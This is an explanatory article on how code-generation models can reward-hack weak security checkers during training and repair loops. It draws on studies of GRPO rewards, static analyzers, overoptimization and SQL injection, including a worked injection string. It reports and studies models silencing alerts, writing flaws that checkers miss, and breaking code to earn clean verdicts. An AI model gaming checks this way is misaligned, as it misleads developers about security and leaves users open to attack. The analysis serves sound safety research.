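# Reward hacking of weak security checkers by code generation models

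## How a security checker's verdict becomes a training reward

Reward hacking of weak security checkers is a failure that can occur when developers train language models to write secure code. A model writes many thousands of programs during training, too many to inspect by hand, so developers score each one with a checker, meaning any automatic judge of code security, and adjust the model to raise the score. A checker covers only part of what makes code secure. The score can rise while the programs remain open to attack or stop doing what the user wanted. Something similar can happen without training, when a finished model keeps rewriting a program until the checker reports no problems.

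Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by giving its attempts a score, called the reward. A security checker's score is a proxy reward because it stands in for the security that the developers want.

### Vulnerabilities and the CWE catalogue

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as handing over private data or running the attacker's commands. SQL injection is a common kind. (SQL is the language in which programs send requests to databases.) A worked example comes from MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws that MITRE, an American non-profit organization, maintains. A program lets each logged-in user search for their own items by name. It builds the database query by pasting whatever the user typed between two quotation marks:

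`owner = '<user>' AND itemname = '<typed text>'`

Suppose a user called wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark inside the typed text ends the item name early, and the rest of the text becomes part of the command:

`owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'`

SQL evaluates AND before OR, and 'a' always equals 'a', so the condition holds for every row and the database returns everybody's items. On servers that accept several statements at once, a slightly longer string can delete the table.

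The usual fix is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the typed text separately from the command, which holds a placeholder for it, so the database never interprets that text as SQL. Cruder fixes can break the program. A filter that strips out apostrophes would lower the risk, as MITRE notes, but it would also record a customer named O'Reilly under the wrong name. Because a fix can make code more secure but less correct, any sensible training set-up measures function as well as security.

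The catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE created in 2006 and which has grown to nearly 1,000 weaknesses. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary page *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* distinguishes a weakness, a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability, from an actual vulnerability in a specific product. Vulnerabilities that become public receive CVE numbers, which belong to a separate list. SQL injection is CWE-89, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second. Checkers and benchmarks label their findings and tasks with CWE numbers, so a checker's detection ability is often described by how many CWEs it covers, as in "covers 18 CWEs".

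### How checkers reach a verdict

Static analyzers inspect source code without running it. Each alert names a rule and a line of code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) describes how three widely used analyzers differ. Bandit, which handles Python, parses a program into a syntax tree, whose nodes are the calls, assignments and expressions in the code, and runs plugins over the tree. A plugin might look for `eval`, a function that executes a string as code. Semgrep applies rules that resemble fragments of source code, with gaps that match anything. Both depend heavily on the form of the code, so in the item search, such a rule could match any query built by joining strings, even if every string is a harmless constant.

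CodeQL instead stores the program in a database and traces how values move through it, across functions if necessary. For injection flaws it uses taint analysis, which searches for a path from a place where outside data enters (a source) to an operation where that data would be dangerous (a sink), with no cleaning step in between. In the item search, the text box is the source, the database call is the sink, and the pasted string connects them. The parameterized version breaks the connection. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents REAL, a framework that trains models on the verdicts of its own detector, which is built on the same principle.

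Taint analysis can only be as accurate as its lists of sources and sinks. Lunghi and colleagues point to mature tools that raise false alarms and miss real flaws because fixed lists don't account for what a particular application is for. Pattern rules also can't detect a missing permission check, because there is no suspicious line to match.

Learned detectors replace written rules with a statistical model fitted to examples of vulnerable and safe code. Wu, Du and colleagues use such a model as a source of reward in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026). A language-model judge needs no special training. It receives the source code with a written list of security criteria and returns a verdict, and one judge can cover many programming languages. Le, Jang and colleagues note in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded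 Feedback* (2026) that datasets for learned detectors contain duplicates, wrong labels and shortcuts that inflate the detectors' measured performance, and that the verdicts of language-model judges vary widely with the prompt and the context.

Security tests run the program. For the item search, a test could create two users, type the attack string as one of them, and fail the program if the other user's items come back. A failure is concrete evidence of a flaw because it comes with the input that caused it, but a test exposes a flaw only if its input triggers that flaw. Le and colleagues add that security is harder to test than functionality. A functional test compares the output with a known right answer, but an exploited program may not crash or look wrong, so catching the exploit may take a check written for that specific weakness.

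### False alarms, misses, precision and recall

A false positive is an alert on secure code. A false negative is a flaw that the checker passes as clean. Two ratios summarize these errors:

- precision = the share of flagged programs that really are insecure;
- recall = the share of insecure programs that the checker flags.

Le and colleagues measured several checkers on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-critical coding tasks in five languages, using test cases with known labels. CodeQL flagged 33.6% of the insecure cases and 18.0% of the secure ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, judging source code, flagged 72.0% of the insecure cases and 50.4% of the secure ones. On 100 insecure and 100 secure cases, those rates would give CodeQL about 34 correct alerts and 18 false ones, for a recall of 34% and a precision of 65%. The GPT-5.2 judge would have a recall of 72% and a precision of 59%. It catches about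 twice as many insecure cases as CodeQL, largely because it flags far more cases of both kinds.

Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 10 programs in 100 are insecure, CodeQL at the same error rates would produce about 3 correct alerts and 16 false ones, a precision of roughly 17%. As a policy learns to write safer code, flaws become rarer, so a growing share of its penalties will be undeserved.

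Recall varies just as much with the kind of flaw. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit over model-written solutions to SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks that target the 25 most dangerous CWEs. The analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure solutions. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no syntactic pattern for a rule to match.

### The two-term reward

Training needs one number per program. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, distinguish three sources for it: external tools such as compilers, tests and analyzers; comparison with a reference solution; and learned evaluators. Tools give the same answer every time, while learned evaluators can drift as the models behind them change. For secure code, a common recipe adds a tool's measure of function to a checker's measure of security.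 Le and colleagues use

r = (1 − λ) · r_func + λ · r_sec

Here r_func is the fraction of unit tests that the program passes. In the simplest version, r_sec is 1 if the checker flags nothing and 0 otherwise. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much security counts relative to function; Le and colleagues set it to 0.5.

Yao and colleagues use the same weighted sum but give −1 to any program that does not run. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) weights functionality at 0.6 and security at 0.4, and turns Bandit's findings into a graded penalty. Because all of these rewards are sums, a program can score on one term without scoring on the other.

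An r_sec of 1 means that the checker found no flaws. The program may be secure, its flaws may fall outside the checker's rules, or it may contain little to check. A false negative gives a flawed program the full security reward, and a false positive denies a secure program that reward. Le and colleagues worry particularly about false positives during training, because repeated penalties on correct code push a policy towards over-defensive programs that work less well.

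### One training step with GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for updating a model with these rewards. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect, then compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO removes the second model and compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

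One step runs as follows. The policy writes a group of programs for one coding task. The checker and the unit tests score each program. The training code then normalizes the scores within the group, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, A_i, is the program's advantage. Finally, the training code adjusts the model's weights to make programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

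Le and colleagues used groups of eight. Suppose eight programs for the item search get the results in the table below, with λ = 0.5. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.22.

| Programs in the group | r_func | r_sec | r | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with a parameterized query | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.15 |
| 1 with an injectable query that no rule matches | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.15 |
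| 3 with an injectable query that the checker flags | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.15 |
| 2 with a parameterized query and a bug that fails half the unit tests | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The update pushes the policy away from the flagged queries, as intended. It also pushes the policy equally towards the safe queries and the injectable query that the rules missed, because all three received the same reward. In this basic form of GRPO, every token (a word fragment, the unit in which the model writes) in a program receives the same advantage, so the line with the query gets no more credit or blame than the first line of the file.

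The method keeps each step small in two ways. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so moving the ratio beyond a set range brings no further gain. It also subtracts a penalty, the KL divergence, which grows as the policy's output probabilities drift away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same policy. If the policy finds an odd way to score well, this penalty reduces the benefit of using it when that means writing very differently from before.

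If the checker flags none of the programs in a group, r_sec adds the same constant to every reward, and normalization removes it by subtracting the mean. With a checker that flags one insecure program in twenty, most groups would train the policy only on functional correctness. Normalization also cancels λ in any group where all the programs pass the same share of unit tests, because λ multiplies both the differences between rewards and the standard deviation that divides them. Giving a distrusted checker a small λ therefore does not weaken its influence on those groups.

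Le and colleagues trained on 655 tasks for 50 passes with eight programs per task, which required scoring 262,000 programs in each training run. A checker used at this scale has to take little compute per program, which favors static analyzers. The policy also has many opportunities to produce, by chance, a pattern that the checker misjudges.

### Preference pairs and repair loops

Checkers can also steer a model without supplying a reward at every step. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Any rule can pick the pairs, so a program that raised no alerts in a security checker could be preferred over one that did.

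DPO differs from GRPO mainly in where the programs come from. According to Shao, Wang and colleagues, DPO trains on samples from the starting model, while GRPO samples from the policy as it changes. They compared offline and online versions of a simpler method on mathematics problems, and the online version performed clearly better late in training. Fresh sampling is an advantage when the score is right, but with a weak checker it also lets a new trick earn reward as soon as it appears. A fixed set of pairs can teach only the tricks already in it.

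A repair loop does not change the model's weights. The model writes a program, a checker examines it, and the model receives the verdict and writes a new version. The loop ends when the checker reports no issues or the process reaches a set limit, which is five rounds for Le and colleagues. Lunghi and colleagues compare several designs. In FDSP, the model reads Bandit's report, proposes several candidate fixes and refines the code with each until Bandit reports no issues. In PromSec, the model never receives the report. Instead, a separate network alters a graph of the code and the model rewrites the program to match, with Bandit used only as the objective and the stopping condition. Self-Refine uses no outside checker and has the model criticize its own code. Lunghi and colleagues' own two methods run Semgrep after each finished line that leaves the code syntactically valid. On an alert,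 they roll the program back and add the finding to the model's input before it continues.

A repair loop selects programs the same way training does. It revises the code until the checker passes it, whether the revision removed the flaw or only hid it from the checker. However, the loop carries nothing over to the next task, and its five rounds explore far less than 262,000 scored programs.

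## What counts as gaming a checker and what does not

A repair loop or training run that ends in a clean verdict may have fixed the program, hidden its flaw or broken it, and the verdict looks the same each time. The outcome is reward hacking if three conditions hold:

- the checker's score rises;
- what the score stands for, code that does its job and resists attack, does not improve with it;
- the rise comes from optimization against that checker.

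Only an independent measurement, such as a held-out oracle, can show whether the code improved. A held-out oracle is a test of security or function that the model cannot access and that is not used to calculate its reward, such as a set of attacks that researchers run after training. Optimization means any search for a higher score, whether it changes the model's weights or just keeps the best of several attempts.

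*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition. A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Suppose a robot cleans three rooms of equal value. If it earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, so the proxy is hackable. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy ignores the kitchen but never ranks a worse job above a better one. The paper proves that when policies can act at random, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. No security checker meets that standard, so all of them are hackable under this definition.

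Whether a policy has hacked its checker depends on where it started. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, and calls it hacking when optimization drives the true reward below what the base policy achieved. That threshold is too lenient for security. A policy that doubles its clean verdicts while its code stays as exploitable as before would not count as hacking, even though its developers would ship the code with more confidence.

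### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

These definitions are versions of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people press on it for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, and each has a counterpart in code security:

- regressional: the score is partly noise, so the top-scoring programs include some lucky ones;
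- extremal: optimization reaches unusual programs where the usual relation fails (fewer alerts normally go with safer code, but an empty file has none);
- causal: the score rewards something that merely accompanies security, such as the tidy comments of careful programmers;
- adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the checker.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used the labels to train proxy reward models of various sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates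 n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With more optimization, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They fitted the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the damage that accumulates with distance. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could take more optimization before the gold score began to fall.

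Noise alone can't make the true score fall like this. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, each extra point of proxy score still comes with about half a point of true score, so the true score lags but keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while independently measured quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word only when quality falls, but during a plateau, too, more training improves only the score. The smooth curves may not carry over to static analyzers, because Gao and colleagues studied learned reward models that give graded scores to everyday requests. An analyzer applies fixed rules, and a policy could suddenly find a gap in them.

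### Why intent is not part of the definition

None of the three conditions depends on what the model knows. The policy may have written the unflagged injectable query by accident among the eight item-search programs that the GRPO step compared, and the update still made that query more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains this with its Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A score maps many behaviors to one value, which creates blind spots, and optimization pushes the policy into them because high scores are easier to get there. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds that keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough, so nothing in the process has to understand the flaw. Experiments by Gao and colleagues support this, since their models overoptimized even though the researchers judged them not capable enough to carry out adversarial strategies.

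Intent is still worth measuring, although an injectable query is equally exploitable whether or not the model planned it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a judge reads a model's reasoning and scores separately whether the model assesses its own correctness, predicts what the evaluator will accept, and identifies a way to exploit the gap between the two. In the paper's coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed a measurable grasp of the evaluator when probed directly. Safety training could partly suppress the hacking in models that had this grasp. Awareness and hacking may well occur together, and awareness probably affects how quickly a model gets around a repaired checker.

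### Five outcomes in the study by Lunghi and colleagues

To tell hacking from honest improvement, a study has to judge security with something other than the checker that guided the model. Lunghi and colleagues did this for three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, without changing their weights. Their rollback method, Steering, adds each Semgrep alert to the user message with a recommended fix, which the model should follow only if it doesn't conflict with the task. The method allows at most five rollbacks per program.

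The researchers chose three Python benchmarks that differ in how well alerts match real flaws. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, each kept only if Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a trial model's solution. The analyzers rarely raise alerts on SecEvalPlus, which has its own security tests. BaxBench has 84 tasks that ask for web applications, and the most frequent alert on them contradicts the specification. Its security tests attack the running server.

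RiskyPy's oracle is a language-model judge, which is itself a checker that makes errors. Lunghi and colleagues compared it with two software engineers on 50 programs. The engineers agreed on 66% of the programs, while the judge agreed with one engineer on 74% and with the other on 72%. The judge is about as good as one human reviewer, so the RiskyPy security figures are less reliable than those from real attacks.

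For every program and every rule that interrupted it, the researchers compared the result with what the same model wrote without guidance, and assigned the first label in this table that applied:

| Label | Meaning | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | The rule still flags the final code, or the unguided program was already secure | Ignored alert, false alarm |
| Broke | The unguided program worked and the guided one does not | Failed fix, obedience to a false alarm, deletion of the flagged function |
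| Already broken | The unguided program did not work either | None; the case is uninformative |
| Silenced | The alert is gone and the program works but is insecure | Hidden flaw, or a genuine fix beside another flaw |
| Solved | The alert is gone and the program works and is secure | Genuine fix |

Did nothing was the most common label for all three models, at 57% to 64% of cases.

Each label applies to one rule, but function and security are properties of the whole program. Suppose alerts for `eval` and for an unsafe XML parser both interrupt a program, and the model replaces the parser correctly but breaks the program when it fixes `eval`. Both rules get the label Broke. If the model fixes both but leaves a missing permission check that no rule covers, both get the label Silenced. The Broke and Silenced rates are therefore upper bounds on the harm each rule did, and the Solved rate is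 a lower bound on the good each rule did. Lunghi and colleagues warn that Silenced does not necessarily mean that the model hid anything.

The order of the labels can instead lead to an undercount of broken programs. If guidance breaks a program that was already secure, the case is labeled Did nothing, because that label comes first. For the BaxBench alert about a required network setting, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases with a working original, but only 38 are labeled Broke. The upper bound on Broke therefore applies only to programs that were insecure at the start, and the total damage may be larger.

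### Outcomes that look like gaming

It is rarely clear from a finished program why it turned out badly. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, asked models to detect reward hacking in records of coding sessions. GPT-5.2's detection score was 45% when it saw each session alone and 63% when it could compare several. Distinguishing hacking from behavior that resembles it also requires a comparison, though a different one in each case.

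If a checker already missed some flaws before optimization, judging whether a policy has gamed it requires comparing results before and after. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs before training, of which the checker flags 50 insecure ones, misses 10 insecure ones and correctly passes 40. After training the checker flags none, so the score has risen from 50 to 100. If 90 programs are now secure and 10 are insecure, training has worked as intended. If 40 are secure and 60 are insecure, the policy has shifted toward flaws that the checker misses. Wahi proposes reporting the gap between proxy and true reward before and after optimization. The gap stays at 10 points in the first case and grows from 10 to 60 in the second.

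Some checkers give no useful signal even before a model optimizes against them. Attacks succeeded on 41.0% of the working BaxBench applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and on 38.6% of those that Semgrep flagged. In the terms of Laidlaw and colleagues, Semgrep's alerts were never a proxy for exploitability in this case, and the mistake was choosing them as one.

A weak model may attempt the right fix and fail, removing the alert but also breaking the program, so the result looks just like a hack. A suitable control is to let the model revise its code without any analyzer, as Self-Refine does. On RiskyPy, Self-Refine cut the share of working programs by Qwen2.5-72B from 82.6% to 58.0%, while Steering cut it to 62.6%. The model often breaks code when it rewrites it, even without an analyzer, so rewriting alone could explain much of the breakage under Steering. Failed fixes can still lead to hacking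 if training rewards broken programs for raising no alerts, because the model will then produce them more often.

Overcompliance is obedience to a false alarm. An alert is text instructing the model to change something, and the model may comply even where the task forbids the change. Researchers could separate overcompliance from hacking by testing the effects of the alert text and the checker's score separately. A model that drops a required feature after reading one alert, with no later verdict to satisfy, is overcomplying, while a policy that never reads an alert and learns to drop the feature because such programs get a higher score is hacking. A repair loop includes both the alert text and a stopping rule based on the verdict, so researchers cannot distinguish the two from its results alone.

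Making code more secure can also make it work less well. An apostrophe filter in the item search blocks some attacks but also removes the apostrophe from names such as O'Reilly. With Steering, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash raised the share of RiskyPy programs that the judge rated safe from 54.3% to 77.6%, while the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. The safety figure alone is suspect, because a program that does not run can look safe. But the share of programs both working and safe also rose, from 52.5% to 64.4%, so on balance Steering improved security despite the lost functionality. Le and colleagues use a similar combined measure, Func-Sec@1, which is the share of tasks whose single generated program passes both the functional and the security tests.

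### Hard cases

Some programs call `eval` on text from a user. Replacing `eval` with Python's literal parser, which accepts only plain values such as numbers and lists, is safer, but whether the edit counts as a fix depends on what the task requires. If the task is to read a list of numbers, the edit is a complete fix. If the task is a calculator, the program no longer works, because the literal parser rejects `2*(3+4)`. One broken calculator may be a failed fix, but a policy that learns to break calculators because it is rewarded when the checker finds no problem is reward hacking.

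Removing a feature is harmless if nobody asked for it. Models sometimes add extras, such as a debugging page that runs system commands, and deleting a flagged extra leaves less to attack without taking away anything the user wanted. But task descriptions can leave out requirements. The code may still pass every functional test after the model deletes a feature the user relied on, and the oracle will then wrongly record an improvement.

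Suppose a model replaces the pasted query in the item search with a parameterized one but never checks that the user is logged in. The program is insecure both before and after the change, so a yes-or-no security oracle shows no progress, and Lunghi and colleagues would label the case Silenced. But the model made a real fix, because the injection is gone. A rising score with a flat security rate can count as evidence of hacking only if the oracle tests for the specific weakness in the alert.

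Removing false alarms can also raise the score without improving security. Suppose the checker flags a secure program and the model rewrites it into an equally secure form that raises no alert. This is not gaming, because the rewrite corrects a wrong verdict and so brings the score closer to the truth. It still seems to satisfy all three conditions, since optimization raised the score and security did not change. False alarms are common on RiskyPy, where the judge rated between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs secure. When the score rises and security stays flat, some of the rise may therefore come from harmless rewriting of this kind.

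### Learned habits and pressure on a fixed model

Training can make a rare trick common, and the policy will then use it on new tasks even when no checker is running. To show this, researchers test the policy on new tasks with a held-out oracle before and after training, ideally alongside a second policy trained on a different reward. The comparison shows how the reward changed the policy's behavior, but researchers can't tell from the weights which programs caused the change.

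Even without retraining, a model that revises its work in response to feedback can also drift away from what people want. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays over five rounds while a second instance of GPT-3.5 scored them. The judge's scores rose and then leveled off, while human ratings ended lower in the last round. Another copy of the judge saw each essay without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The inflated scores therefore depended on the history that author and judge shared, and the gap became insignificant when the two saw different amounts of it. A static analyzer has no memory of earlier rounds, so this mechanism can't affect it, but it could affect a language-model judge inside a repair loop.

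A repair loop can show that a checker passes bad programs and that a model reaches them within a few rounds. It doesn't show that training would find the same programs or teach the model to write them habitually. The model's response may also reflect its earlier training, which could have taught it to follow feedback in general. The loop's effects end with the task unless someone saves the result as a standing instruction. Wahi describes a production system in which one change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favored, but didn't improve precision at finding defects. Such a prompt affects every later input, as a trained habit would, but people can read and delete it.

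Most of the evidence on security checkers, including all of the results from Lunghi and colleagues, comes from fixed models. Le and colleagues tested fixed models in a repair loop and also trained models, and checker scores diverged from held-out results in both experiments. However, they used no weak checker in both. Attacker-written tests, CodeQL and a language-model judge guided the repair loop, while the static analyzer from REAL and a learned reward model called SecCodePRM supplied the training rewards. The study therefore cannot show whether training would teach a model the tricks that a fixed model finds in five rounds of repair.

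## Evidence that the reward can rise while real security does not

Comparing a checker's score with held-out results requires a measure that tests the same program for both function and security. Two separate percentages don't determine how many programs are both functional and secure. If 70% of a model's programs work and 70% are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

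Many studies of secure code generation measured function on one set of tasks and security on another, which left open whether the same programs were both correct and secure. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) ran both kinds of check on the same programs. It tested PromSec, the repair loop that rewrites a program until Bandit raises no alerts, with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,140 Python tasks. PromSec raised the share of programs that passed Bandit from 75.4% to 84.7%. But the share that passed all their unit tests fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the share that passed both the unit tests and three static analyzers fell from 32.2% to 24.5%. PromSec caused these drops without changing the model's weights, and a study that used only Bandit would have missed them.

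### Three joint measures

Two other measures combine function and security, as Func-Sec@1 does:

- Secure-Pass@k = the share of programs, with k generated per task, that pass every unit test and contain no vulnerability;
- SAFE@k = a softer version of Secure-Pass@k that gives partial credit to programs that pass some of their unit tests.

Dai and colleagues introduced SAFE@k because a secure program that fails one test may still save a developer most of the work. For one task, the formula is

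SAFE@k = (1/k) · Σ secure_i · (e^(p_i) − 1) / (e − 1)

Here secure_i is 1 if the i-th program has no vulnerability and 0 if it has one, p_i is the fraction of unit tests the program passes, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a model writes two versions of the item search. One uses a parameterized query but passes half the unit tests, so it scores (e^0.5 − 1)/(e − 1), or about 0.38. The other passes every unit test, but its query is injectable, so it scores 0. SAFE@2 is the average of the two, 0.19.

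A program that fails completely on either property scores zero on all three measures, but it can still get part of the two-term training reward. For example, an empty file passes no unit tests but raises no alerts, so it gets half of the maximum reward when λ is 0.5.

A joint measure is still unreliable if its security check misses vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues counted a program as secure if none of three static analyzers, CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, raised an alert. When they checked a few dozen programs by hand, they found 21 that were vulnerable. CodeQL had flagged 2 of these, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. A policy could raise this kind of Secure-Pass score by writing code with flaws that the analyzers miss.

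Security tests avoid that weakness. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 119 tasks with tests that observe what a program does when it runs. A time limit catches programs that an attacker can stall, and a memory checker catches C programs that read outside their allotted memory. Each task also has a secure solution and at least one insecure solution. All of these pass the functional tests, but the insecure ones fail a security test. This shows that the tests can detect the flaw and that a programmer can avoid it without losing functionality. The task descriptions never hint that security matters. Flaws that no test triggers still go unnoticed, so Func-Sec@1 probably overstates security somewhat.

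### The gains reported for REAL

Yao and colleagues presented REAL at NeurIPS 2025. CodeQL worked poorly on their tasks, so they wrote their own detector, which covers 18 CWEs. They chose to catch as many flaws as possible, accepting more false alarms. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. Their main dataset, SecCodePLT+, has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that the two larger models solved before and after training.

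| Model | Passes unit tests | Passes REAL's detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 28.0 | 33.5 | 11.0 |
| 3B after training | 73.8 | 84.8 | 60.4 |
| 7B before training | 29.9 | 39.0 | 11.0 |
| 7B after training | 75.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 |

The unit-test column is good evidence of progress because the models did not train on these tasks. The detector column is weaker evidence because the detector that scored the test programs also supplied the training reward. If the policy learned to write flaws that the detector misses, this column would rise just as it would for real fixes.

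Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned each model directly on secure reference solutions. At 7B, the fine-tuned model passed the unit tests on 86.6% of tasks, compared with 75.6% for REAL. REAL had the higher joint score, 61.6% to 46.3%, only because far more of its programs passed the detector.

Another experiment has the same problem. Yao and colleagues replaced the detector's reward with one based on SecCodePLT+'s security tests, then used the detector to judge the result. At 7B, the detector passed 47.0% of the programs from the policy trained on tests and 82.9% of those from the policy trained on the detector. A policy will usually do better on the checker it trained against, so this is weak evidence of which reward produced safer code. The policy trained on the detector also passed more unit tests, 75.6% against 63.4%, which the choice of security judge can't explain.

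There are also signs that the models learned something useful from the detector. On SafeSQL, a dataset about SQL injection, a 7B policy rewarded only for passing unit tests got better at them, but the share of its programs that passed the detector fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. With both rewards, every program passed the detector and 85.9% also passed the unit tests. Yao and colleagues show that over such a run, a 0.5B policy first misinterpreted the task and pasted user input into the query, then used a parameterized query with the wrong logic, and finally got both right. A parameterized query is a real fix for SQL injection, so for this flaw the detector's pass rate and actual security probably rose together.

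### SecCodePRM as a reward

In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score code block by block as another model writes it, with blank lines separating the blocks. The training data pairs vulnerable code with its corrected version. The researchers labeled the blocks that the correction changed as vulnerable and the rest as secure.

The score of a block, r_i, is the probability that it is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable, so it runs from −1 to 1. The score of a whole program is a weighted average that favors the risky blocks:

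R = Σ w_i · r_i, with w_i proportional to e^(−r_i/τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the risky blocks dominate. For a program with two blocks that score 0.8 and one that scores −0.6, the plain average is 0.33, while the weighted score with τ = 1 is −0.14. But if the program gains ten more harmless blocks that score 0.8 and the other scores stay the same, the weighted score rises to about 0.45, although the risky block is still there. Whether trained policies pad their code in this way is an open question, but a score averaged over blocks can reward it.

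Yu and colleagues excluded two datasets in which the vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as the secure ones, because a model could do well on them by judging length alone.

The SecCodePRM paper suggests using its model as a reward for reinforcement learning but does not test this. It tests the model as a vulnerability detector on complete and partial programs, and uses it to choose between candidate continuations from a fixed model. With up to 20 candidates on CWEval, the paper reports gains of 11.09% in the share of working programs and 12.98% in the share that were both working and secure. Choosing among 20 candidates optimizes against a scorer far less than training does.

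### The retest with reinforcement learning

Le and colleagues trained policies on both rewards and evaluated them with tests. They built on REAL's code and kept its training tasks, test tasks and functional reward, but replaced PPO with GRPO. They trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with λ = 0.5 and repeated every run with three random seeds. All runs used the same settings, including a batch size of 64 tasks, which gave about 500 batches over 50 passes through the training tasks. A small penalty on KL divergence, with a coefficient of 0.001, was the main limit on how far the policies drifted from the starting model.

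Their third reward was their own, FALCON, which runs each program, attacks it with scripts and checks what happens. To save compute, they had another model, Qwen3-8B, write a fixed set of attack scripts for each training task in advance. The table gives the share of the 164 test tasks whose program passed the benchmark's own functional and security tests, which were not used in any reward.

| Source of the security reward | Func-Sec@1 at 3B | Func-Sec@1 at 7B |
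|---|---|---|
| REAL's detector | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |

All the policies steadily raised their own training reward. At 3B, the rewards from REAL and SecCodePRM kept rising while the held-out score began to fall, a pattern Gao and colleagues called overoptimization. At 7B, the policies trained on those two rewards gained less than FALCON's, but the divergence was less clear.

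Each test task is worth 0.61 points, so FALCON's lead over REAL is about 17 tasks at 3B and 19 at 7B. Because the lead appears at both sizes, it is unlikely to be chance. REAL's lead over SecCodePRM at 7B is about four tasks, too few to rank the two.

The weaker policies still improved on the untrained model. Func-Sec@1 cannot exceed the share of programs that pass the functional tests, and Yao and colleagues found that the untrained 3B model passed the unit tests on only 28.0% of these tasks. Assuming that both teams ran the same unit tests, the untrained model could have scored at most 28.0%. The 3B policy trained on SecCodePRM scored 29.46%, slightly above that limit, and the one trained on REAL scored about ten points above it. By Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold, then, neither policy was hacking. In the 3B runs, though, the last stretch of training raised the reward and lowered the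 quality of the code.

### Other explanations for the gap

The training reward is measured on the 655 training tasks and Func-Sec@1 on the 164 test tasks. A policy that sees every training task 50 times could memorize solutions that don't help on new tasks. Its reward would then rise while its Func-Sec@1 fell, even if the security checker made no mistakes. The reward is also a sum, so an increase could come from any of its terms. In the SafeSQL runs by Yao and colleagues, the detector's part of the reward reached its maximum before the unit-test part did. If the same happened in the retest, much of the late increase in reward may have come from passing the unit tests of the training tasks.

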